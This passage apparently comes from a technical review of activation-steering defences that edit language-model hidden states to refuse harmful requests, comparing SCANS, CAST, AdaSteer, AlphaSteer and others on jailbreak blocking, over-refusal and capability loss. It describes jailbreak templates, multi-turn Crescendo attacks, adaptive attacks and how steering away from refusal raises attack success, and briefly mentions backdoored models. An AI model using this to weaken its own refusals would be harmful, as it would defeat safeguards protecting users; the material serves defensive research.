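They apply it in the middle layers, which are layers 10 to 20 in the 7-billion-parameter models. For Llama 2 7B, the threshold T is 0.75 and the editing strength λ is 3.5. Refusal rates on XSTest and OKTest changed as follows:

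| Model | XSTest, safe | XSTest, unsafe | OKTest, safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.0% → 9.2% | 100% → 93.5% | 53.7% → 0.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 34.4% → 7.2% | 99.5% → 97.5% | 20.3% → 0.3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 20.8% → 5.6% | 88.0% → 87.0% | 19.0% → 3.0% |
| Vicuna 13B | 16.8% → 9.2% | 98.0% → 93.5% | 19.3% → 3.3% |

On average, over-refusal fell by 25 percentage points on XSTest and 26 on OKTest. The method did less well on OR-Bench's hard subset, where Llama 2 7B still refused 60% of the prompts, down from 91%.

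Wang, Hu and colleagues compared SCANS with their own method on Llama 2 7B. The model answered 91.8% of the safe XSTest prompts with SCANS and 85.2% with their method, but it also answered 6.5% of the unsafe prompts with SCANS and none with theirs. SCANS reduced the model's general knowledge more than their method did, lowering its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 47.2% to 40.5%. The loss was under one point in the two 13-billion-parameter models.

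The results depend heavily on the threshold. For Llama 2 7B, refusal rates on XSTest were:

| T | Safe prompts refused | Unsafe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.6% | 71.0% |
| 0.75 | 9.2% | 93.5% |
| 0.70 | 33.2% | 99.5% |
| 0.60 | 65.2% | 100% |

Cao and colleagues chose 0.75 because it worked best on the benchmarks they report, so performance on new requests could be worse. They also tuned λ for the Vicuna models, using 3.5 for XSTest but 1.5 for a set of plainly harmful requests in the 7B version. In deployment, λ would have to be set without knowing which benchmark a request resembled.

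At T = 0.60, the edited model refused 65% of safe prompts, while the original refused 58%. SCANS has no neutral option, so it pushes every harmless request it misclassifies further toward refusal, including some the model would otherwise have answered. A gate that leaves uncertain requests unedited would prevent some of these refusals.

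## Edits that act on some requests and leave others alone

Adding the same vector to a model's activations on every request can stop nearly all jailbreaks, but it can also make the model refuse safe requests and do worse at maths. Sheng and colleagues tested this as a baseline for AlphaSteer. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the share of jailbreaks blocked from 49% to 100% but cut the share of safe XSTest prompts answered from 92% to 4%. In Qwen2.5-7B, it cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 96% to 1%.

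To spare ordinary requests, the size of the edit has to depend on the hidden state. Researchers have arranged this in three main ways:

gate: h ← h + g(h)λd, where g(h) is 0 or 1

variable strength: h ← h + λ(h)d

learned map: h ← h + λΔh, where Δ is a matrix

The edit for role-playing models has a gate of the first kind, and SCANS uses a similar test to choose which direction to steer. All of these methods rely on harmful and ordinary requests having different hidden states, but the kind of difference they need varies.

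### A separate vector for the gate

The role-playing method uses one vector both to test a request and to edit its activations. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called CAST, which uses a condition vector c to detect a category of request, such as harmful requests, and a separate behaviour vector v to produce the refusal.

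To compute the behaviour vector v, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of compliant replies, giving 10,000 pairs. They averaged the hidden states over the tokens of each opening. Both halves of a pair contain the same instruction, so v should encode refusal rather than harmfulness.

The condition vector comes from 4,050 machine-written harmful prompts paired with ordinary requests from the Alpaca dataset, with hidden states averaged over all the tokens of each prompt. Each vector is the first principal component of the pooled hidden states, which is the direction along which they vary most.

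The gate projects the hidden state onto c and computes the cosine between the state and its projection:

proj(h) = ((c · h) / (c · c)) c

score = cos(h, proj(h))

By this formula, the score is the absolute value of cos(h, c). With c = (0, 1), the state (3, 0) scores 0, and (3, 2) and (3, −2) both score 0.55. In practice, Lee and colleagues also apply tanh to the projection, which limits large entries, but h and −h still get the same score.

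A grid search selects the gate's layer, its threshold, and whether it opens above or below that threshold. The selected combination has the best F1 score, which balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms, on the training prompts. The researchers choose the editing strength and the layers for v by hand. Once the gate opens, the edit applies to the rest of the reply.

They tested the method on 450 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The table shows how often three of their seven models refused:

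| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0.0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Adding v without the gate made the models refuse more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts. With the gate, they were about as selective as Llama 2 13B, a safety-trained model that refused 88.4% of the harmful prompts and 3.0% of the harmless ones.

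However, the harmless test prompts came from Alpaca, as did the harmless prompts for the condition vector, so the gate may detect Alpaca prompts rather than harmless prompts in general. The search result for Hermes 2 Pro makes this more plausible. Its gate opens for scores *below* 0.048, when a prompt is almost at right angles to c, and a prompt could score that low simply because it is unlike anything in the training set.

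Maths problems seem to have this effect. When Sheng and colleagues applied CAST to three newer models, none solved any problems from GSM8K or the harder MATH500. In Llama-3.1-8B, most of the maths problems scored on the same side of the threshold as the harmful prompts.

Condition vectors can also cover narrower categories than harmful requests in general. Lee and colleagues built separate ones for hate speech, legal opinions, sexual content, health and crime, and combined them into rules such as "refuse if the request is about hate speech or legal advice". Reversing the comparison makes a model refuse everything outside a category, which could keep a health assistant on its subject. This worked better for categories whose meaning was more distinct from the others. For example, restricting a model to hate speech was more effective than restricting it to legal opinions.

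### Strength that depends on position

A gate gives every request that passes it the same push, although some need a larger one. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *AdaSteer*, set the strength from the request's position along two directions:

d_R = (average h of refused harmful requests) − (average h of answered harmful requests)

d_H = (average h of answered harmless requests) − (average h of answered harmful requests)

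The first comparison holds harmfulness roughly constant and the second holds the response constant, so the method avoids the usual problem of mixing harmfulness with refusal. The researchers call d_H the harmfulness direction, although it points toward harmless requests.

Let μ be the average hidden state of answered harmful requests. The method measures how far a new request lies from μ along each direction, and turns each position into a strength using a straight line:

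λ_R = w_R × ((h − μ) · d_R) + b_R

λ_H = w_H × ((h − μ) · d_H) + b_H

Zhao, Guo and colleagues fitted the first line using harmful requests that the model answered. They added d_R at various strengths and recorded the strength that produced a refusal, which was higher for requests further from refusal. For the second line, they used harmless requests that the model refused and recorded how strong an opposing edit had to be before the model answered. They then adjusted both lines using a validation set with a small number of jailbreaks.

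The full edit is

h ← h + λ_R d_R + λ_H v_H, where v_H = (d_R · d_H) d_R

The bracket in v_H is a single number, so v_H lies along the same line as d_R. We can therefore rewrite the edit as

h ← h + (λ_R + λ_H (d_R · d_H)) d_R

AdaSteer measures the hidden state along two directions but moves it along only one. If d_R · d_H is negative, AdaSteer pushes a harmless-looking request away from refusal, which offsets the push toward refusal.

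Average values for Llama-3.1-8B show why the second reading matters. All the requests in this table are ones that the unedited model answered:

| Requests | Position along d_R | λ_R | Position along d_H | λ_H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with added nonsense text | −26.4 | 0.08 | −17.0 | 0.01 |
| Jailbreaks in other languages | −68.9 | 0.17 | −14.7 | 0.07 |
| Ordinary requests (AlpacaEval) | −51.0 | 0.09 | 6.0 | 0.22 |
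| Alarming but safe requests (XSTest) | −40.7 | 0.08 | 18.4 | 0.32 |

Ordinary requests lie between the two kinds of jailbreak along d_R, so no single threshold on d_R could separate them from both. Along d_H, ordinary requests are on the opposite side from the jailbreaks. λ_R levels off at about 0.08, which suggests the method has a minimum strength that the formula omits.

The method blocked most jailbreaks in all three models the researchers tested. In the table, the second column is an average over seven kinds of attack, and the third is an average over XSTest and OKTest. AlpacaEval compares the edited model's replies with the original's, so 50% means they are equally good.

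| Model | Jailbreaks blocked | Safe requests answered | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45% → 92% | 94% → 98% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41% → 92% | 95% → 91% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30% → 86% | 86% → 93% | 48% |

Without the second term, Llama answered 74% of the safe requests. When the researchers replaced v_H with the reverse of d_R, the results changed much less. Llama answered 95% of the safe requests, and Gemma answered 97%, more than with the full method. The researchers present this as evidence for using v_H, but the formula implies that the two vectors differ only in length if they point the same way. The benefit of d_H seems to come from measuring how harmless a request is rather than from pushing in a new direction.

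### A map that sends harmless states to zero

AlphaSteer replaces the gate and the fitted lines with a matrix. The matrix Δ turns each hidden state into its own edit:

h ← h + λΔh

Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be zero for harmless requests and equal to the refusal direction d for harmful ones.

Consider the harmless requests first. Put their hidden states side by side as the columns of a matrix B. The requirement is

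ΔB = 0

Each entry of Δh is a row of Δ multiplied by h, so every row of Δ must be at right angles to every harmless state in the sample. The vectors that meet this condition form the null space.

With thousands of samples, B is large, so the method uses the smaller square matrix BBᵀ instead. For any vector x,

xᵀBBᵀx = ‖Bᵀx‖²

The right-hand side adds up the squares of x's products with all the harmless states. It is zero only if x is at right angles to every one of them, so B and BBᵀ have the same null space. The eigenvectors of BBᵀ whose eigenvalues are zero span this space. With these eigenvectors as the columns of a matrix U, the projection onto the null space is

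P = UUᵀ

Multiplying a hidden state by P removes its component in the span of the sampled harmless states and keeps the rest, so PB = 0. If Δ has the form MP, then ΔB = MPB = 0 for any matrix M. The edit therefore has no effect on the sampled harmless states, and M can be chosen to change the harmful ones.

Let H contain the hidden states of harmful requests and let R contain a copy of d for each of them. The method chooses M to minimise

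‖MPH − R‖² + α‖MP‖²

The first term measures how far the edits are from the refusal direction. The second penalises large entries, to reduce overfitting. This is regularised least squares, which has an exact solution. Writing X for PH and setting the derivative with respect to M to zero gives

(MX − R)Xᵀ + αMPPᵀ = 0

M(XXᵀ + αPPᵀ) = RXᵀ

M = RXᵀ(XXᵀ + αPPᵀ)⁺

where ⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a version of the matrix inverse that also works when some directions are missing. No gradual training is needed.

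### What the guarantee covers

In the two-dimensional example, harmless states such as (3, 0) lie along the first axis, so the null space is the second axis. A harmful request is at (3, 2) and d is (0, 2). With no penalty (α = 0), the solution is

Δ = [[0, 0], [0, 1]]

This matrix deletes the first number and keeps the second. With λ = 1, it has these effects:

| Request | Hidden state | Edit Δh | Result |
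|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, in the sample | (3, 0) | (0, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Harmful | (3, 2) | (0, 2) | (3, 4) |
| Harmless, not in the sample | (3, 0.5) | (0, 0.5) | (3, 1) |

The edit doesn't move the first request, and it wouldn't move one at (5, 0), because the guarantee covers any combination of sampled states. The guarantee doesn't cover the request at (3, 0.5), whose chance of refusal rises from 12% to 50% according to the earlier probe. A disguised harmful request at the same point would get the same small push, a quarter the size of the push for the plainly harmful request.

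Whether real harmless requests resemble (3, 0) or (3, 0.5) depends on the sample of harmless prompts. Sheng and colleagues used about 14,000, mostly from Alpaca. With only 3,000, Llama answered 58% of safe XSTest prompts, down from 91%, but still blocked about as many jailbreaks. The smaller sample left more directions open for the edit to use, and some harmless requests had components in those directions.

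The researchers measured coverage as the share of a new harmless state's squared length that lies in the sample's main directions. In Llama, coverage was 96% to 99% at every layer, which is encouraging but doesn't rule out a large edit. The state (3, 0.5) has 97% coverage, since 9 / 9.25 = 0.97, but the edit still makes it much more likely to lead to a refusal. This is because the remaining 3% lies in the direction in which harmful requests differ from harmless ones.

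### Treating small eigenvalues as zero

Adding (3, 0.5) to the sample doesn't solve the problem, because the edit then no longer affects any request, harmful or not. The vectors (3, 0) and (3, 0.5) point in different directions, so together they span the whole plane. No direction is at right angles to both, so P becomes zero.

The same thing is likely to happen in a real model. Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states have 4,096 entries, and 14,000 varied prompts will probably use every direction at least slightly. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the smallest eigenvalues as zero even when they aren't. By default, they do this for 60% of the directions.

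In the example with two harmless states, the eigenvalues of BBᵀ are about 18.1 and 0.12. Treating the smaller one as zero makes the null space the direction (−0.08, 1.00). The harmless states have components of −0.25 and 0.25 in this direction instead of zero, and the squares of these components add up to the ignored eigenvalue, 0.12. The harmful state has a component of 1.74. If Δ sends the harmful state to (0, 2), it sends the harmless ones to about (0, −0.29) and (0, 0.28). A small eigenvalue therefore means that the sampled states move little on average, but none is guaranteed to stay exactly unchanged, and a few could still move a lot.

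Sheng and colleagues varied the share of directions that they treated as empty in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Share treated as empty | Jailbreaks blocked | Safe XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 92.8% | 50.9% | 81% |
| 30% | 92% | 92.4% | 49.9% | 80% |
| 60% | 93% | 91.2% | 48.1% | 84% |
| 90% | 98% | 88.4% | 45.3% | 78% |
| 99% | 99% | 78.0% | 34.3% | 33% |

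A larger null space gives the edit more ways to detect harmful requests, but also more ways to affect harmless ones. Increasing it from 10% to 60% of directions blocks more jailbreaks with little effect on harmless requests. At 99%, the method protects only the few directions in which harmless states vary most, and the model loses much of its ability in maths.

At the default setting, AlphaSteer blocked over 90% of jailbreaks in three models and changed most other scores by only a few points:

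| Model | Jailbreaks blocked | Safe XSTest prompts answered | AlpacaEval | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% → 93% | 92.4% → 91.2% | 48.1% | 45% → 46% | 81% → 84% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21% → 97% | 97.2% → 95.6% | 48.1% | 67% → 65% | 96% → 95% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 25% → 98% | 82.0% → 79.2% | 48.5% | 44% → 43% | 79% → 79% |

The harmful training prompts included 1,000 jailbreaks, but none of the seven kinds used in the test. The maths scores come from only 100 problems per set, so differences of a few points could be due to chance. GPT-4o had to classify each reply to a jailbreak as either a refusal or a successful attack, so some replies counted as refusals may have been garbled text.

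The editing strength, λ, also needs careful tuning. Against one kind of jailbreak that scrambles text, Llama blocked 2% of attempts at λ = 0.4 and 99% at λ = 0.5. A more flexible map didn't help. When the researchers replaced the least-squares fit with a small neural network, Llama blocked about as many jailbreaks but answered only 64% of the safe XSTest prompts.

They also tested an attacker who knew about the edit and could optimise against it. With AlphaSteer, Llama still blocked 95.5% of attempts after 200 optimisation steps, compared with 79.5% when every request got the same vector and 57.5% with no edit. A longer or different attack might succeed more often.

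### Images and video

Vision-language models convert an image into tokens and pass them to a language model along with the text. Harmful images are harder to collect than harmful text, so a refusal direction found from text would be useful if it also worked on images. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) found that it does, but that the model's hidden states for images, even safe ones, tend to lie toward refusal. When they strengthened each state's component along the text direction at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the model refused 96.4% of safe images.

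Their method, MARS, first subtracts the part of the hidden state that comes from the input being an image. To estimate this part, they average the hidden states for randomly coloured images, which have no content to refuse. Let m be that average and u the text refusal direction scaled to length 1. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their formulas reduce to

if (h − m) · u > 0, then h ← h + ru

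Otherwise the state doesn't change. The step r is the distance from h − m to the nearer of two text averages, one for accepted prompts and one for refused prompts. The researchers use this limit to keep the edited state close to states the model normally produces. But a state barely above zero still gets the full step, so a small error in m could turn an answer into a refusal.

The table shows how often five models refused to describe an image:

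| Model | Unsafe images | Safe images |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2% → 43.3% | 0.1% → 1.3% |
| Molmo2 8B | 0.2% → 68.1% | 0.1% → 7.3% |
| InternVL 3.5 8B | 11.2% → 70.4% | 0.5% → 10.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 14.2% → 78.5% | 0.1% → 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 22.9% → 51.1% | 0.1% → 0.6% |

Without the subtraction, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of safe images. The text direction also raised refusals of unsafe videos, from 28.8% to 88.2% in Qwen3-VL but only from 4.7% to 11.9% in InternVL. D'Incà and colleagues report that the edit barely changed four models' scores on MMMU, a test of knowledge and reasoning about images. Qwen3.5's score dropped from 50.8% to 38.2%, even though the model refused hardly any safe images in the other test.

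*Principled Steering via Null-space Projection for Jailbreak Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applies the null-space method to images that an attacker has subtly altered. With no limit on the alterations, the rate of successful jailbreaks fell from 54% to 7% in MiniGPT-4, from 76% to 13% in Qwen2-VL and from 54% to 10% in LLaVA-v1.5. Scores on ordinary image questions changed by less than two points. ASTRA, an earlier steering method without the null-space constraint, had already lowered the jailbreak rates to 9%, 15% and 12%, so the constraint may add only a little protection.

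Zhu and colleagues also add a term to the least-squares problem, meant to suppress harmful features. As printed, the term would pull the edit toward those features, and the published solution doesn't minimise the published formula. Their code would show which version produced the results.

They found that about eight harmless samples were enough, which is hard to reconcile with the drop Sheng and colleagues saw when going from 14,000 samples to 3,000. Eight samples can span at most eight of a hidden state's thousands of dimensions. Perhaps the ordinary image questions in the test varied little in the directions the edit used. A test with harmless but more alarming images would be more demanding.

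### Offering an alternative

The methods described so far aim for a refusal, which is often one unhelpful sentence. If someone asks how to get into another person's email account, a better reply might be a short refusal with a reason and a pointer to the provider's recovery process. *ALTSTEER* (Kwon, Lim and colleagues, 2026) edits hidden states to produce such replies.

Their gate averages the cosine between the hidden state and the refusal direction over all layers, and opens if the average is above zero. Averaging makes the gate more selective. In Qwen2.5-7B, 98.9% of the requests that opened it were harmful. A gate at a single layer opened for nearly every request, so only 39.4% of the requests that opened it were harmful.

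When the gate opens, the method adds two vectors. One is the refusal direction. To compute the other, Kwon and colleagues gave the model the same harmful requests under two sets of instructions, one asking for a bare refusal and one asking for a refusal with a reason and a safe alternative. They subtracted the first average from the second and removed the component along the refusal direction. The strengths change as the reply gets longer:

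λ_ref(i) = λ_ref(0) × (1 − √(i/T))

λ_alt(i) = λ_alt(0) × (1 + √(i/T))

Here i is the number of tokens so far and T is the maximum, 512. In Llama-3.1-8B, the refusal strength starts at 1.5 and the alternative strength at 1.0. After 128 tokens they are 0.75 and 1.5, and at 512 tokens they would be 0 and 2.0. The reply therefore starts as a refusal and then turns toward an alternative.

On four sets of harmful requests, the share of Llama's replies that offered an alternative rose from 24.5% to 74.6%, but 18.0% of those alternatives contained unsafe material, up from 8.6%. As a share of all harmful requests, safe alternatives rose from 22.4% to 61.1% and unsafe ones from about 2% to 13%. That could be a bad trade for a system whose main purpose is to prevent harm. When only the alternative vector was used, 24.9% of the alternatives contained unsafe material, so starting with a refusal does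 help.

Qwen2.5-7B already offered alternatives in 89.8% of its replies, and the edit slightly reduced the share of safe ones, from 84.3% to 83.1%.

### How separate the regions have to be

Maths problems are a useful test of these methods because they are clearly harmless but look unlike everyday requests. Kwon and colleagues compared three methods on the whole of GSM8K:

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
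|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 82.9% |
| CAST | 0.4% | 1.1% |
| AdaSteer | 71.8% | 7.4% |
| ALTSTEER | 74.3% | 83.2% |

AdaSteer's collapse in Qwen didn't show up in its original evaluation, which had no maths. AlphaSteer wasn't in this comparison, but Sheng and colleagues refitted it without maths in the harmless sample. Accuracy on GSM8K stayed at 84% in Llama and fell from 95% to 91% in Qwen. The other harmless prompts evidently covered most of the activation directions involved in maths problems.

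The methods fail differently because they make different assumptions about the hidden states:

| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| CAST | One score separates harmful requests from every other kind of request. |
| AdaSteer | Positions along two directions predict how strong the edit should be, even for unfamiliar requests. |
| AlphaSteer | Harmful requests have components in directions that harmless ones hardly use. |
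| MARS | After subtracting one average, images divide along the text refusal direction. |
| ALTSTEER | Requests that need an edit already lean toward refusal. |

AlphaSteer needs harmful states to stand out in a direction where harmless ones barely vary, which is a stronger requirement than being separable by a threshold. Suppose harmless requests lie at (3, 0) and (3, 1) and harmful ones at (3, 2). A threshold on the second number would separate them perfectly, but the harmless states span the plane, so their exact null space contains only the zero vector.

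ALTSTEER's assumption protects ordinary requests but limits what the gate can catch. The gate missed about 23% of harmful requests in Llama and 19% in Qwen, even though the models already refused most of the requests in the test. Jailbreaks that suppress the refusal signal should be harder to catch, since AdaSteer's measurements show that successful jailbreaks can lie further from refusal than ordinary requests do.

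The choice between the methods depends on how they behave on requests unlike their training data. Sheng and colleagues didn't test AdaSteer, and Kwon and colleagues didn't test AlphaSteer. A direct comparison would leave whole subjects, such as maths, law and medicine, out of the harmless training data, tune each method to block the same share of jailbreaks, and then count how many harmless requests in those subjects each method refuses.

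## Side effects of editing, and the comparison with training and prompting

An edit that makes a model refuse harmful requests is only worth using if the model still works well otherwise. Users will notice if it knows less, reasons worse, ignores instructions, writes clumsily or becomes curt. An edit aimed at refusals could also shift the model's political opinions or moral judgements, which users may not notice. One test can't cover all these changes, and even a test of one ability can miss a lot.

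### What an unchanged score can hide

Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 exam questions correctly. If an edit makes 60 correct answers wrong and 60 wrong answers correct, the score is still 70%, even though the results of 120 questions have changed. A tester would have to compare the answers one by one to notice these changes.

Gated edits are harder to test, because the gate may hardly ever open on the benchmark:

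loss in score = (share of questions that open the gate) × (average loss on those questions)

If the gate opens on 1% of the questions and the edit ruins all of those answers, the score falls from 70% to about 69.3%. That loss would be easy to miss, because a score on 1,000 questions has a standard error of about 1.4 points. But a user whose requests often open the gate would often get ruined answers. Testers should therefore report how often the gate opens, and score the requests that open it separately.

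The format of the test matters too. In a multiple-choice exam, the model only has to produce the right letter. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) steered 16 models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. They warn that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. To test tone, judges need to compare whole replies, because a friendly answer and a rude one can be equally correct.

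Researchers can also make an edit look safer than it is by tuning it separately for each benchmark. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) prevents this by testing one fixed configuration for control over the target behaviour, ordinary usefulness and robustness under stress. Under this rule, Cao and colleagues would have to choose one strength for SCANS instead of tuning it separately for different benchmarks, as they did. Hewitt also calls for strong evaluations, because the network may process any intervention in complex ways.

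### A refusal feature that damaged maths

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) found large side effects in Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that already had extensive safety training. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder with 24,576 features on the model's sixth layer. They then asked the model for a manual on making a Molotov cocktail, which it refused to write, and found that fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens during the refusal. They amplified candidates from this set and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals on 250 questions from WildGuard, a collection of plain and disguised prompts.

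Their edit fixes the chosen feature's activity at a constant c and keeps the rest of the hidden state, including the part that the autoencoder fails to rebuild:

h ← h + (c − z)f

Here f is the feature's direction and z is its original activity. The edit keeps the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, so reconstruction error can't explain any damage. A feature is inactive (z = 0) most of the time, so the edit usually just adds the fixed vector cf, as the basic edit would without a gate.

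O'Brien and colleagues compared two values of c with a system prompt that told the model to consider safety before replying. They also tried attention steering, which makes some attention heads attend more to that prompt. The multi-turn column shows the average result across five topics of Crescendo, an attack that gradually leads to a harmful request over several turns.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused, WildGuard | Multi-turn attacks that succeed | Safe prompts refused, WildGuard | Safe prompts refused, XSTest | MMLU | GSM8K |
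|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 55.9% | 6.0% | 21.6% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Safety prompt | 69.5% | 29.4% | 18.1% | 55.2% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 67.7% | 56.4% | 71.5% | 56.3% | 69.1% |
| Feature, c = 10 | 90.7% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Feature, c = 12 | 96.0% | 32.6% | 68.4% | 45.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

Both settings of the feature made the model refuse over 90% of the harmful WildGuard prompts, but the stronger one, c = 12, severely damaged its general abilities. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, which has four options per question, and at this setting the model kept only about a quarter of its lead over guessing.

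O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals in the model's answers to these benchmarks, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lower exam scores. The model gave wrong answers instead, and on MMLU it chose option C far more often than any other. Scores fell in every category of the exam, including maths, which has no obvious connection to refusal.

To test whether the damage was specific to refusal, the researchers amplified a feature for Western philosophy, which they had found in the same Molotov refusal. This could lower the scores even more. In one reply, the model claimed that the computer scientist Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Constantly and strongly amplifying one feature seems to be harmful, whatever the feature represents.

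*Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) offers a partial explanation for the side effects. It found that the most important neurons for safety overlapped substantially with those for helpfulness. Activating the shared neurons in the way that favours helpfulness made the models less safe, and vice versa, which would explain over-refusal. But the neurons for reasoning were distinct, so the overlap doesn't explain the maths results. The constant push is a more likely cause, especially since AlphaSteer, which is designed to leave ordinary requests unaffected, blocked most jailbreaks with little effect on maths.

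Repeating the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B produced a similar trade-off. Refusals of harmful WildGuard prompts rose from 59.8% to 80.0%, while accuracy fell from 68.0% to 59.1% on MMLU and from 78.9% to 60.7% on GSM8K. The paper also reports that over-refusal on XSTest rose from 8% to 60.65%. The GSM8K score after editing is also 60.65% to two decimals, so one of the two may be a copying error.

### How the feature compares with a safety prompt

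The safety prompt left both exam scores almost unchanged and did slightly better than the feature against multi-turn attacks. It did much worse than the feature on WildGuard and caused more over-refusal on XSTest. However, the feature was chosen using WildGuard questions, so WildGuard was not an equally independent test of the two methods.

The multi-turn average also hides a very uneven result. The table shows how often the attack succeeded on each topic:

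| Topic | No defence | Safety prompt | Feature, c = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Molotov cocktail | 87.6% | 96.6% | 45.5% |
| Vaccine | 21.9% | 7.1% | 17.2% |
| Pay | 23.7% | 28.6% | 17.4% |
| Malware | 79.8% | 7.8% | 40.4% |
| Manifesto | 66.7% | 6.7% | 42.6% |

The feature's largest advantage was on Molotov cocktails, the topic of the refusal where the researchers found it. On the other four topics, attacks succeeded 12.5% of the time with the safety prompt and 29.4% with the feature. The feature reduced attack success on every topic, so its effect isn't limited to Molotov cocktails, but on this evidence a developer would mostly prefer the prompt for long conversations.

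### Steering one trait can change refusals

Steering a model toward or away from another trait can also change its refusals. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits including sycophancy, openness and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They computed the vectors from pairs of multiple-choice answers, using contrastive activation addition, and added them to six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They then gave the models harmful requests, both plain and wrapped in one of two simple jailbreak templates.

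For harmful requests written plainly, the vectors typically changed the share that the models answered by less than 15 percentage points. With a jailbreak template, the change often exceeded 30 points. The largest increase was 57 points and the largest decrease was 50.

Some of these effects make sense. A vector for sycophancy generally made models comply more, as one might expect of a model that wants to please. But a vector for coordinating with other AIs made them comply less. The meaning of a trait was therefore a poor guide, and Li and colleagues looked at geometry instead. For each vector, they measured how quickly jailbreak success changed with the editing strength:

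slope = (success at strength 1.5 − success at strength −1.5) / 3

They compared this slope with the cosine between the vector and the model's refusal direction. For one of the jailbreak templates, which makes the model begin its reply with a set sentence, the results were:

| Model | Correlation between cosine and slope | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.15 | 2% |
| Llama 2 7B | −0.93 | 87% |
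| Gemma 7B | −0.93 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.92 | 85% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −0.95 | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | −0.94 | 88% |

In every model but the smallest, vectors that pointed toward refusal made jailbreaks succeed less often, and vectors that pointed away from it made them succeed more often. The correlations are strong, but the published statistics imply that each is based on only about nine vectors. The same pattern appeared with harmless requests. In the Qwen models, the vector for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed toward refusal and sharply increased refusals of these requests, while a vector for one kind of self-awareness pointed away from refusal and reduced them.

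If the overlap causes these changes, removing it should prevent them. Li and colleagues subtracted each vector's component along the refusal direction, much as Wang, Hu and colleagues did to separate false refusals from true ones. This reduced the changes in jailbreak success by an average of only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. In Qwen2.5 14B, the average change under the template in the table fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

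That reduction is surprisingly small, given that the overlap explains about 90% of the variation. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves further directions they didn't remove, or that later layers recreate the part they removed. The overlap may also be mostly a marker for something else that differs between the vectors in the same way, such as a general tendency to go along with the user. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) describes continuing disagreement about whether overlap with safety directions predicts side effects, and cites work in which making vectors orthogonal did not stop one behaviour from interfering with another.

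Adding a refusal vector could shift the model's stated opinions as well as its refusals. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so if a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights points partly toward refusal, the refusal vector also points partly toward opposing LGBTQ rights. This is a prediction from the geometry, and it should be tested before anyone relies on it, because removing the overlap had a weak effect.

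*SteeringSafety* (2025) comes closer to such a test. It measured unintended changes on 18 datasets, using five steering methods and three model families. Steering refusals often made moral judgements worse, and steering against hallucination shifted political views unpredictably. Social behaviours were the most vulnerable, with losses of up to 76%. The benchmark steered models to refuse less, as a jailbreak would, so steering them to refuse more might have different side effects. The side effects also varied between models, so an edit that causes none in one model may still cause some in another.

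### Vectors from single neurons

Computing a refusal vector usually requires labelled examples or a trained autoencoder. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, look for vectors that the model already contains. An MLP's output is a sum over its neurons:

MLP output = a₁(h)w₁ + a₂(h)w₂ + a₃(h)w₃ + …

Each neuron i adds a fixed vector wᵢ to the residual stream, scaled by an activation aᵢ(h) that depends on the current hidden state h. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron as a steering vector gated by context. A researcher can use a neuron for editing by adding a multiple of wᵢ to the hidden state.

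In work done through Anthropic's fellows programme, they selected neurons by the text that activates them and by their contribution to the output, using either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. Using these neurons, they steered open-weight models about as well as trained methods did. They tested steering in general, so the result doesn't establish how well neurons would work for refusals, where a useful edit must also avoid making the model refuse harmless requests.

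Adding wᵢ at a fixed strength discards the neuron's own gate, so the edit would need another gate to control when it applies. The neurons themselves might serve as one. Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons detect harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer with labelled examples would therefore probably do better to train a classifier as the gate.

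### Prompting as a baseline

The broadest comparison of editing, prompting and training is *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which studied concepts rather than refusals. It tested 23 methods of making Gemma 2 2B and 9B express given concepts in their replies, using 15 measures of success, side effects and dependence on data.

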